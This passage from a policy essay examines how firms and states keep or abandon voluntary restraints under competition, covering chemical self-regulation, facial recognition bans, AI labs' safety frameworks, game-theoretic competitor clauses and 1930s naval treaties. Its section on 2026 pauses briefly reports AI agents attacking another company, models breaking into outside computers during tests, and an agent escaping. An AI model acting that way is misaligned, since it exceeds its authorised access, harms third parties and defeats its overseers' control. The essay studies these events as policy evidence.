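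Companies chose whether to join, which could distort the comparison. If the companies that expected the most trouble reducing pollution joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by predicting each company's membership partly from conditions at its other plants. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

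A study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 found no reduction in pollution attributable to the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7–9% more toxic air pollution per employee than comparable plants elsewhere, a difference equal to roughly a year of the industry's normal improvement. This result depends heavily on a statistical correction. Before any adjustment, air pollution per employee was falling by 11.8% a year at members' plants and 2.6% at other plants. The correction also assumes that plants in the same company do not share cleaner methods, so it would be less reliable if they did.

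Neither study isolates the effect of competition, because members also faced little penalty for breaking their promises. American nuclear operators had a stronger arrangement. Their industry body twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. The chemical association introduced outside certification in 2002. King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance.

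### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three technology companies limited their sales of facial recognition within a few days. IBM said it would stop selling "general purpose" facial recognition and would not support mass surveillance or racial profiling. Amazon barred the police from using its Rekognition system for a year, hoping to give Congress time to write rules. It exempted organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims. Microsoft would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law, its president, Brad Smith, said, according to Computer Weekly.

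Some of the business was likely to go to other companies. Clearview AI, a specialist in facial recognition, said it would increase its efforts as the larger companies left the market. AI Business reported that Smith had warned that the country would be no better off if responsible companies ceded the market to others. He wanted Congress to act, but it did not pass a law.

Amazon's one-year limit expired in 2021 with no federal rules imminent, and the company extended it indefinitely (Biometric Update). In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. The software can also analyze images without facial recognition, and neither Amazon nor the department would say whether the FBI had access to that feature, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*.

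IBM signed a £54.7 million contract in 2023 to build a biometrics system for Britain's Home Office. Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reported that the system would offer facial recognition to immigration and police officials. Campaigners called this a reversal. IBM replied that the system is not a tool for mass surveillance because it compares photographs with a database and cannot process video. Whether IBM broke its promise to back off "general purpose" facial recognition depends on the meaning of "general purpose", which the company had left itself free to interpret.

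Microsoft kept to its position in at least one part of its business. In 2024, its terms for the OpenAI models sold through its cloud service banned facial recognition by or for American police departments.

None of the three companies formally withdrew its restraint, and Amazon extended its own, although competitors kept selling facial recognition to the police. But these sales were a tiny part of what the three companies earned, and in 2020 they could also damage the companies' reputations. The companies therefore gave up little by keeping the restraint, as the United States did by keeping its pledge on anti-satellite tests.

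### What AI companies promised

Firms can give up much more by keeping promises about AI development. In July 2023, seven companies made the first joint set of these promises, eight voluntary commitments to the White House that included outside testing of their models and protection of the weights. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

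These grades probably understate what the companies did, because a company may protect its weights well and still have good reasons not to describe how. They also provide little evidence about restraint under competition, since none of the eight commitments required a company to stop anything.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both promises from its principles in February 2025. Two of its executives justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI development.

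By then Google's competitors were already moving into military work. OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on military uses from its terms in January 2024, and Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. The order of events suggests that competition helped end Google's restraint, although the war in Ukraine had also made many people in the technology industry more willing to work on weapons. Google had kept the promise for more than six years, and for most of that time few of its main competitors were seeking such work.

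The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar provisions at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had reached the same capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework added comparison with competitors as a possible reason to deploy a model. Meta's threshold applied only if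 its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous act, so Meta might not have to stop if a rival's model had the same ability.

Stelling and colleagues worry that these clauses could lower standards everywhere, because if one company relaxes its safeguards, the others can cite it to justify relaxing theirs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues, by contrast, that a fixed threshold puts a company at a disadvantage when its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

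### How firm the promises to halt were

The same assessment scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. One criterion was whether the company had a clear policy of halting development when its safeguards fell short.

| Company | Score for its commitment to halt | Main reason it did not score higher |
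|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | Would halt development at its highest threshold, but did not cover withdrawing a model already in use |
| Anthropic | 50% | Would pause training, but used weaker language about models already in use |
| Meta | 50% | Would stop only if its model "uniquely" enabled the danger |
| xAI | 50% | Said only that it "may" shut a system down |
| Most of the other eight | 25% or less | Vague or optional commitments |

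Stelling and colleagues scored the wording of the policies, and acknowledge that a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The scores also involve judgement, and it is debatable, for example, whether xAI's "may" deserves the same mark as OpenAI's promise to "halt further development". But the quotations support their broader conclusion that an outsider could rarely use these documents to predict whether a company would stop. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders made all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

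Some promises became weaker while the assessment was under way. In February 2025 xAI said that it "would" take certain steps, such as having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said that it "may" take them. Google DeepMind's older framework defined one threshold as speeding up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with recent years, and the newer one left out the number. Neither company clearly justified the changes.

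### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a bigger change and explained it at length. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whether or not other companies paused. An exception in the policy could, however, lower the required safeguards if competitors were less careful. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the commitment to pause with published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

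Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The careful developers also lose their place at the frontier, where they can study the most capable models and influence how others build them. Amodei repeated part of this argument in November 2026, writing that a halt was infeasible and undesirable and that authoritarian states must not be the first to build advanced AI. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

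Another argument for the change is that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If a bad test result forces the company to stop, everyone involved has a reason to interpret the result favourably. A company that can respond more flexibly may find it easier to admit that a model is dangerous.

Critics replied that Anthropic had removed the pledge just as it was becoming relevant. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine in February 2026 that without fixed tripwires the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic could also have foreseen the competition, since it already had several strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop is meant to hold even when stopping would hurt the company.

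A company is right to count leakage against a unilateral pause, but Anthropic could have estimated it in 2023. The change looks like the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Promising to pause was attractive while the thresholds were distant, because it reassured regulators and recruits and required little sacrifice, but it became less attractive as the company neared them. The pledge lasted about two and a half years, during which Anthropic never had to pause for long.

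### Pauses in 2026

Although Anthropic had given up its general promise to stop, it and OpenAI held back work five times between August and November 2026.

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models intended for deployment, while it made its research systems more secure and extended its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported, and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

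Anthropic's first pause came at about the same time, after the company disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. The company did not quantify the cost.

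OpenAI's pause in late September, after an agent escaped, went further and covered some internal use of its most capable models as well as training and testing. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI has since complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. It has not estimated what the pause cost.

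On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI lost whatever it would have earned from the model, but the gap was short because GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

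Anthropic announced the last of the five on 30 November. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to meet a higher safety standard before starting. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, including some senior technical leaders. It had already fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

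Much of Anthropic's business continued during the delay. Smaller research projects went on, and the company had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier. But it also postponed the general release of some other advanced models that fell short of its standards, and restricted internal use of one model during testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

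Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, so it did not need to raise money during the delay. But it now had public shareholders who could object to lost sales.

### Thresholds or executives

No threshold fixed in advance appears to have caused any of the five pauses. Executives made each decision at the time.

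| Restraint | What led to it | How long it lasted | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, August | An attack by its agents | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | A quarter of production engineering projects paused during a security sprint |
| Anthropic's training environments, August | Break-ins by its models | Several weeks | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September | An agent's escape | No end date announced | "Real", but not disclosed |
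| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Behaviour in internal tests | Until a successor appeared in November | Sales from one model |
| Anthropic's next model, November | A decision to raise its own standards | At least six weeks | Six weeks, and more than 100 staff moved |

Anthropic's delay comes closest to a rule, because training has to wait until the company meets a standard. But Anthropic raised the standard when it decided on the delay, and will judge for itself whether it has met that standard.

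The existing thresholds played so little part partly because the companies had designed them mainly for another purpose. Altman wrote in September that older policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focused on deploying finished models, while the new problems arose during development and testing. OpenAI had therefore begun writing a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable (Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). The safety case could become a trigger if training has to wait until an independent reviewer accepts it.

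### What Meta and Google did meanwhile

Neither Meta nor Google appears to have announced a comparable pause in training. On 10 August, about a week before OpenAI described its first pause, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model whose weights anyone can download. With the release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for fewer American restrictions on such models, according to Hindustan Times. In mid-September he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He also said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat.

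Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. On 30 September, while OpenAI was dealing with its second pause, Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, and at first gave only a limited group access to it.

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused, their competitors kept going, though with some caution. Meta and Google had also had similar problems, with models breaking into other companies' systems during tests, but they responded without a general halt. How much business moved to them is unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and both released new models in November.

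### How much competition a restraint can survive

One reading of this record is that restraint can survive competition. OpenAI stopped work without knowing what its rivals would do, and Anthropic delayed a model although nothing had gone wrong. Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and that companies need not wait for a law before acting.

Amodei describes a way that such restraint could benefit a firm. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out. He says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. In September, Anthropic committed itself to hosting outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and within days Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, though not necessarily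 because of recruiting. But hosting evaluators doesn't take a product off the market, so a company gives up much less by copying that practice than by copying a pause. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he has an interest in saying so.

The less hopeful reading is that firms keep restraints only when they are short, partial and self-chosen. Every pause of known length lasted weeks. Each company kept selling its existing models and could end its pause when it liked. Companies had a worse record of keeping promises that might have required more of them. Google gave up its pledge on weapons, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, and several companies wrote exceptions that depend on what their competitors do.

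A company's lead over its rivals determines roughly how long it can pause without falling behind. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If Anthropic's nearest competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half of the lead, and a six-month pause would leave Anthropic three months behind. No company is known to have lost its position because of any of the five pauses.

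But the pauses may have been short because the problems were quick to fix. A company can repair a leaky sandbox in two weeks and then has no reason to stay shut. A short pause shows that competition cut it short only if the company restarted before solving the problem, and outsiders cannot tell whether that happened.

Even so, the second reading fits the evidence better, because it explains why companies weakened their open-ended promises in the same period in which they accepted short delays. Anthropic, for example, dropped a commitment that could have stopped it for an unknown length of time, and nine months later chose a delay whose length it controlled. The facial recognition bans lasted much longer, but the companies gave up very little by keeping them.

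This evidence covers only two companies over four months. The companies decide which pauses to announce and how to describe what they gave up, and a laboratory that delayed a model without announcing it would not appear in the record. Nobody has yet seen a leading AI company pause long enough to lose its lead, or pause because a threshold required it when its executives wanted to continue.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January. If it extends the delay while a competitor releases a stronger model, that will be better evidence of restraint than any of the pauses in 2026. If it starts training on time, outsiders will learn much less, unless Anthropic publishes its standard for satisfactory progress and lets someone else check that it was met.

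## Deciding what the rule says about competitors

A rule-writer who expects some rivals to keep working has to decide whether that should change the rule. The competitor clause can take four basic forms:

- Under an unconditional clause, the developer stops whatever its rivals do.
- Under a matching clause, it stops only if they stop too.
- Under a lead clause, it stops only while it is ahead of them.
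- Under a relaxation clause, it stops at the limit, but the limit loosens if a rival passes it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a relaxation clause, and Anthropic has been close to a lead clause since February 2026.

### What each clause does to a rival's choice

Suppose that two developers each have a model that has crossed the threshold. The losses in this table are invented.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
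|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | Each loses 2 | Developer loses 8, rival loses 1 |
| Developer continues | Developer loses 1, rival loses 8 | Each loses 6 |

Under an unconditional clause, the rival loses 2 if it stops and 1 if it continues, so it continues. The developer then loses 8 if it keeps its promise but only 6 if it breaks it. Anyone who works this out in advance has reason to doubt the promise.

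A matching clause changes the rival's choice. If the rival continues, the developer will too and the rival will lose 6, so it does better to stop and lose 2. But once the rival has stopped, the developer can gain by secretly carrying on, so the clause is credible only if somebody can check that the developer has stopped too. If both developers have matching clauses, each can wait for the other and neither ever stops. They need a common date or an outside body to call the stop, and companies that arrange this between themselves have to consider competition law.

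A lead clause is easier for the developer to keep, because the developer gives up only an advantage it already has. But a three-month lead allows a stop of only two months if the rival speeds up by half. The rival gains from the stop, so it has a reason to hide its progress to make the stop last longer. If every developer adopts a lead clause, only the leader has to stop, and nobody has to stop when several are tied for the lead.

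A relaxation clause gives the rival much the same incentive as a matching clause, but the developer stops first, so the two aren't stuck waiting for each other. However, a single rival who doesn't mind a race can release everyone else from the limit.

All of this assumes that a rival does better by continuing alone than by stopping. If the danger is so great that continuing alone would reduce the rival's payoff by 3 instead of 1, the rival will stop even if the developer's clause is unconditional.

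### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes how much safety developers would give up to win a race. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

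A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

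*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if µ is at least *en*.

The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2, so the largest possible capability gap counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
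| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger grows with enmity, with how much the teams know about capabilities and, in most versions of the model, with the number of teams. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, which is just enough to stop the second team from trying to overtake it. A larger lead therefore leads to more safety, which favours lead clauses. But a lead clause requires someone to measure the lead, and in this model the teams would be safer not knowing it.

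*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, reaches the opposite conclusion. It models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The difference may come from timing. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint with their own, which is the response a matching clause depends on. The clause's drafters could reduce the conflict by having inspectors report whether a rival has stopped without revealing how capable its models are.

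The 2013 model also leaves out much that matters for a suspension. In the model, no team can stop and restart, and only the winner can cause a disaster, so an accident in a trailing laboratory does no harm.

In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind tended more towards the unsafe option. If an unconditional clause causes a careful developer to lose its lead during a suspension, that developer may therefore be more willing to take risks after it restarts.

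### When nobody can see clearly who cheated

Matching and relaxation clauses depend on knowing what rivals are doing, which can be difficult. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a cartel with the same problem. Its members agree to limit output to keep the price high, but each sees only the market price, not how much the others sell. A low price may mean that a member cheated or that demand was weak.

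The members can still sustain the agreement by setting a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a set number of periods and then resume their restraint. In Green and Porter's model, this threat prevents cheating, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The members can work out that nobody cheated, but they still have to fight the price war because cheating would be profitable if they didn't respond to low prices.

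The same logic applies to a shared pause. In a simplified version, the pause is worth 4 a month more to each developer than racing, and a developer that secretly cheats gains an extra 3 that month. A monitor sometimes raises an alarm, after which all developers race for a fixed time before pausing again.

| Chance of an alarm in a month when all comply | Chance when one cheats | Shortest race that deters cheating | Time spent racing although nobody cheats |
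|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | One month | 2% |
| 10% | 60% | Two months | 17% |
| 30% | 50% | None is long enough | – |

In the middle row, developers that all comply go about ten months before an alarm and then race for two, so each gains 40 over 12 months, or 3.3 a month. Cheating makes an alarm 50 percentage points more likely, and an alarm loses a developer two months of average gains, or 6.7. A developer that cheats gains 3 but loses 3.3 on average, so cheating leaves it worse off. With a one-month race, it would lose only 1.8, which is less than it gains.

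In the bottom row, false alarms are so common that the pause is worth little, and no threat to end it can deter cheating. A designer who wants a matching clause should therefore estimate how often monitors would accuse a compliant rival, as well as how often they would catch a cheat.

Unlike a price war between members of a cartel, which is good for customers, a race between AI developers puts everybody else at risk. A different penalty, such as a fine, would therefore be better if it hurt a developer that cheats as much.

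### The leakage test

Whether leakage cancels the benefit of a stop depends on how careful the rivals are. Let L be the leakage, and let each unit of activity be k times as hazardous when rivals carry it out. For each unit of harm the stop removes, rivals add L × k units, so total harm falls only if L × k is below 1.

If 70% of the activity moves to rivals (L = 0.7) who are 1.5 times as hazardous (k = 1.5), L × k is 1.05, so the activity that moves does 5% more harm than the suspended activity would have done. If the suspended developer had a third of the market, total harm from the market would rise by about 1.25%.

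To account for this, the designer can multiply M, the harm from a miss, by 1 − L × k in the threshold formula. If L × k is 1 or more, stopping has no direct benefit, however dangerous the model is, though the threat of a stop may still be useful.

#### Swordfish and turtles

Hawaii's swordfish boats set long lines of hooks, which also catch endangered sea turtles. After a federal court ordered a reduction in these captures, the government closed the fishery in 2001. It reopened in 2004 under new rules, which are listed in *Spillover Effects of Marine Environmental Regulation for Sea Turtle Protection* (Chan and Pan, 2015). Boats had to use circular hooks and fish bait, could fish less than half as much as before, and had to stay within annual limits on turtle captures. Those limits work as a suspension trigger, since reaching one closes the fishery for the rest of the year. This happened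 in March 2006, after the boats caught 17 loggerhead turtles.

Foreign boats fish for the same swordfish, and American shops can import what Hawaii doesn't catch. Foreign fleets typically catch more turtles per ton of fish. Rausser, Hamilton and colleagues (2008), in *Unintended Consequences*, treated the 2001–04 closure as a natural experiment and argued that it had moved both the fishing and the turtle captures to other fleets. Chan and Pan estimated the effect in a separate model. *Spillover Effects of Environmental Regulation for Sea Turtle Protection*, a summary by the federal oceans agency NOAA, reports "strong spillover effects", with total turtle captures rising when Hawaii produced less swordfish. If that is right, L × k was above 1 and the closure harmed the turtles it was supposed to protect.

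The estimates depend heavily on what foreign fleets would have caught if Hawaii had stayed open. If their catch was going to rise anyway, the closure did not cause the increase. Critics argue that there is little evidence of a transfer during those years. Records of turtles caught by foreign boats are also poorer than Hawaii's. The studies count captures, not deaths, so they overstate the harm wherever boats release turtles alive. This also makes the size of k uncertain, because turtles released by one fleet may be more likely to survive than those released by another.

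The 2004 rules may have made later closures more likely to backfire. If the new hooks and bait halved Hawaii's captures per ton while foreign boats kept their old equipment, k doubled. Similarly, the better an AI developer's safeguards are compared with its rivals', the more harm it may do when a suspension sends its customers to them.

L will vary with the kind of work that stops. It could be close to 1 for a suspended service, since customers can switch easily, and lower for a suspended training run, since a rival needs spare chips and staff to take over the work.

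### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Rivals may also stop because they fear the danger themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much such fear would make a group cooperate. They divided 400 students into groups of ten and assigned ten groups to each of four versions of a game. Each student received €11 to spend on chips, and could buy up to ten at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students announced how many chips they intended to buy, but these announcements were not binding.

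When everyone knew that the threshold was 150, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups reached it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine of the ten groups bought so few chips that they were certain to lose, and the tenth had a 93% chance of losing. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, no group had more than a 20% chance of avoiding the loss. All 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold lost.

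The students with an uncertain threshold promised about 16 chips each, slightly more than the others, and then bought about eight. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded from a questionnaire that many had used their promises to encourage other people to buy.

The payoffs determine how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so it is worth buying only if it adds at least €0.95 in safety. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. The added safety is then worth €15/R, which is at least €0.95 only if R is at most 15.8.

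Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with narrower ranges.

| Possible thresholds | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
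| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With the range of 145–155, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, but with 140–160, every group lost. The figures for 150 and for 100–200 match those of the 2012 experiment and appear to come from the same groups, so the later paper is not an independent replication of the original finding. It does show that cooperation breaks down about where the formula predicts.

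AI developers know much less about where their danger begins than the students did. The students' results suggest that agreeing on an exact figure for the rule would not solve this problem. Buying 200 chips would have made any group safe, and 29% of the students with the widest range proposed it, but the students did not keep to that figure because nothing happened to a group that missed it by a little. An agreed threshold needs a definite penalty for crossing it. A matching or relaxation clause can supply one, because rivals stop holding back once a developer crosses the threshold.

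The students played one round for money after some practice, in groups of ten people who all had the same options. The leading AI developers are fewer and unequal, and they compete constantly, so they have more chances to punish each other and more to disagree about.

### The escalator clauses

Diplomats wrote relaxation clauses into two naval treaties in the 1930s. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in April 1930, limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits. Under Article 21, a country could exceed its limits if it judged that new ships built by an outsider materially affected its security. It only had to tell the other two how much it would add and why. They could then add ships in proportion.

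In July 1936, Britain used what became known as the escalator clause, announcing that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) attributed this to an emergency in the Mediterranean and to building by outsiders, who had begun or planned more than 70 submarines in Europe. The United States followed "very reluctantly" with the same amount.

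Japan was entitled to about 28,000 tons. According to the press report *Old Naval Vessels*, it decided to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines, although Britain had named only destroyers. A British official told the American ambassador, Bingham, that the British government did not find the submarines very alarming. In December, Britain used the clause again to keep five old cruisers. The navy minister said the international situation had deteriorated (Hansard, 1936), which is a much looser reason than new ships built by an outsider. Japan kept one old cruiser in response.

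So a clause designed with France and Italy in mind had increased fleets in the Pacific. The effect was small, because the ships were old and due for scrapping and the limits expired at the end of the year. But because the other two countries had the right to a proportionate increase, one country's problem had relaxed the limits on all three.

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936, contained two further versions. One was automatic, so nobody had to judge anyone's intentions. The treaty limited battleships' guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty had not agreed to the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit rose.

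The other version, Article 25, applied if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits (35,000 tons for battleships). A party could then exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required. It first had to give its reasons, consult the others about keeping the increase as small as possible, and wait three months.

Early in 1938, the three governments suspected Japan of building battleships above 35,000 tons but could not prove it. Johnson, an American diplomat in London, reported that France had been unable to establish this with certainty. The U.S. State Department (1938) objected to using Article 25 because there was "no completely convincing evidence". A former American negotiator preferred another article, which covered any change of circumstances but let a country change only its building plans for the year, not the size of its ships. The department eventually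 accepted Article 25 and proposed to give a Japanese refusal as the reason.

On 30 June 1938, the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Britain had wanted a lower figure and said it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard (1938). Germany signed a similar agreement with Britain the same day, which gave it the right to build larger battleships too.

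The suspicion was correct, since Japan had begun the battleship *Yamato*, of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. Yet the newspaper report *Navy Strength* records that Japanese naval circles regretted the American decision in April 1938 and suggested that it would force Japan to build bigger ships. The clause had not restrained Japan, and using it gave the Japanese navy a public excuse for the bigger ships it was already building.

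A developer with a relaxation clause could face the same problem of proof, since a training run is easier to hide than a battleship. The clause could treat a rival that refuses inspectors as having crossed the limit. This would give rivals a reason to let inspectors in, but it would sometimes relax the limit in response to a rival that was only protecting its secrets.

### Matching the clause to the danger

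Relaxing a limit because a rival has done so is easier to justify for misuse than for accidents. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second model with the same ability may add little risk, because anyone determined enough can use the first. With accidents, each developer that relaxes its limit adds to the risk. If two developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%, so the second developer nearly doubles that chance by following the first.

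An unconditional clause is therefore the better starting point for accidents, at least when the stop is short enough that the developer can bear the loss. A developer is more likely to keep to a long suspension under a matching clause, provided that monitors can tell which rivals are complying. A lead clause suits a developer that would otherwise promise nothing, but the rule should name an outsider to measure the lead.

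If the drafters allow relaxation, they can borrow the naval treaties' requirements for notice, reasons and a new upper limit, though a three-month wait may be too long for a company whose lead is only three months. An outside body should decide whether the rival has exceeded the limit. The drafters should also say what ends the relaxation. Under Article 25, the right to exceed the limits lasted until the treaty expired, even if the country outside the treaty scrapped its ship. An AI rule could restore the original limit once the rival is back below it.

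## Making the trigger binding

In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger took part in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had an inherited liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and drugs. Researchers infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and he died four days later.

The trial's written plan included a suspension trigger, which required the researchers to halt and consult the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if patients' livers reacted too severely. The FDA later found that the researchers had carried on after several earlier patients had such reactions. It also found that Gelsinger's blood ammonia had been above the trial's limit shortly before the infusion. The university disputed some of these findings. In January 2000 the FDA stopped all human trials at the institute. Five years later the university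 and a participating hospital together paid about $1 million to settle a civil case, without admitting wrongdoing.

The people running the trial also took the readings, and the FDA did not see them in time. The lead researcher had founded a company with a stake in the method, so he had a reason to continue the trial.

Another American trigger, the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, failed because Congress kept overriding it, and better measurement would not have helped. Under this law the White House budget office keeps a running account of what new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit. If the account is in debit at the end of a session of Congress, the president must order cuts across a range of programmes, including Medicare and farm support. The readings are public and nobody seriously disputes them, but Congress cancelled or postponed the cuts each time, so none had taken effect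 by the end of 2025. In December 2017 President Trump signed a large tax cut and, on the same day, a spending bill that kept the tax cut out of the account. Congress repeatedly postponed the cuts due for the pandemic relief law of 2021, and in November 2025 it set the account back to zero.

A legislature can rewrite any trigger it puts in a statute. Pay-as-you-go was especially easy to cancel because the cuts would have hurt patients and farmers who had nothing to do with the new laws, so both parties wanted to avoid them. Automatic cuts under a different law did take effect in March 2013, when the parties could not agree on a replacement. For AI, this suggests that the stop should apply to the developer whose model crossed the threshold and disrupt as few other people as possible. Otherwise Congress will cancel the stop to protect them, as it blocked the ban on saccharin.

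### From publication to statute

A developer can bind itself in several ways, which differ in who would notice a breach, who could stop the work, and what the developer would lose by breaching.

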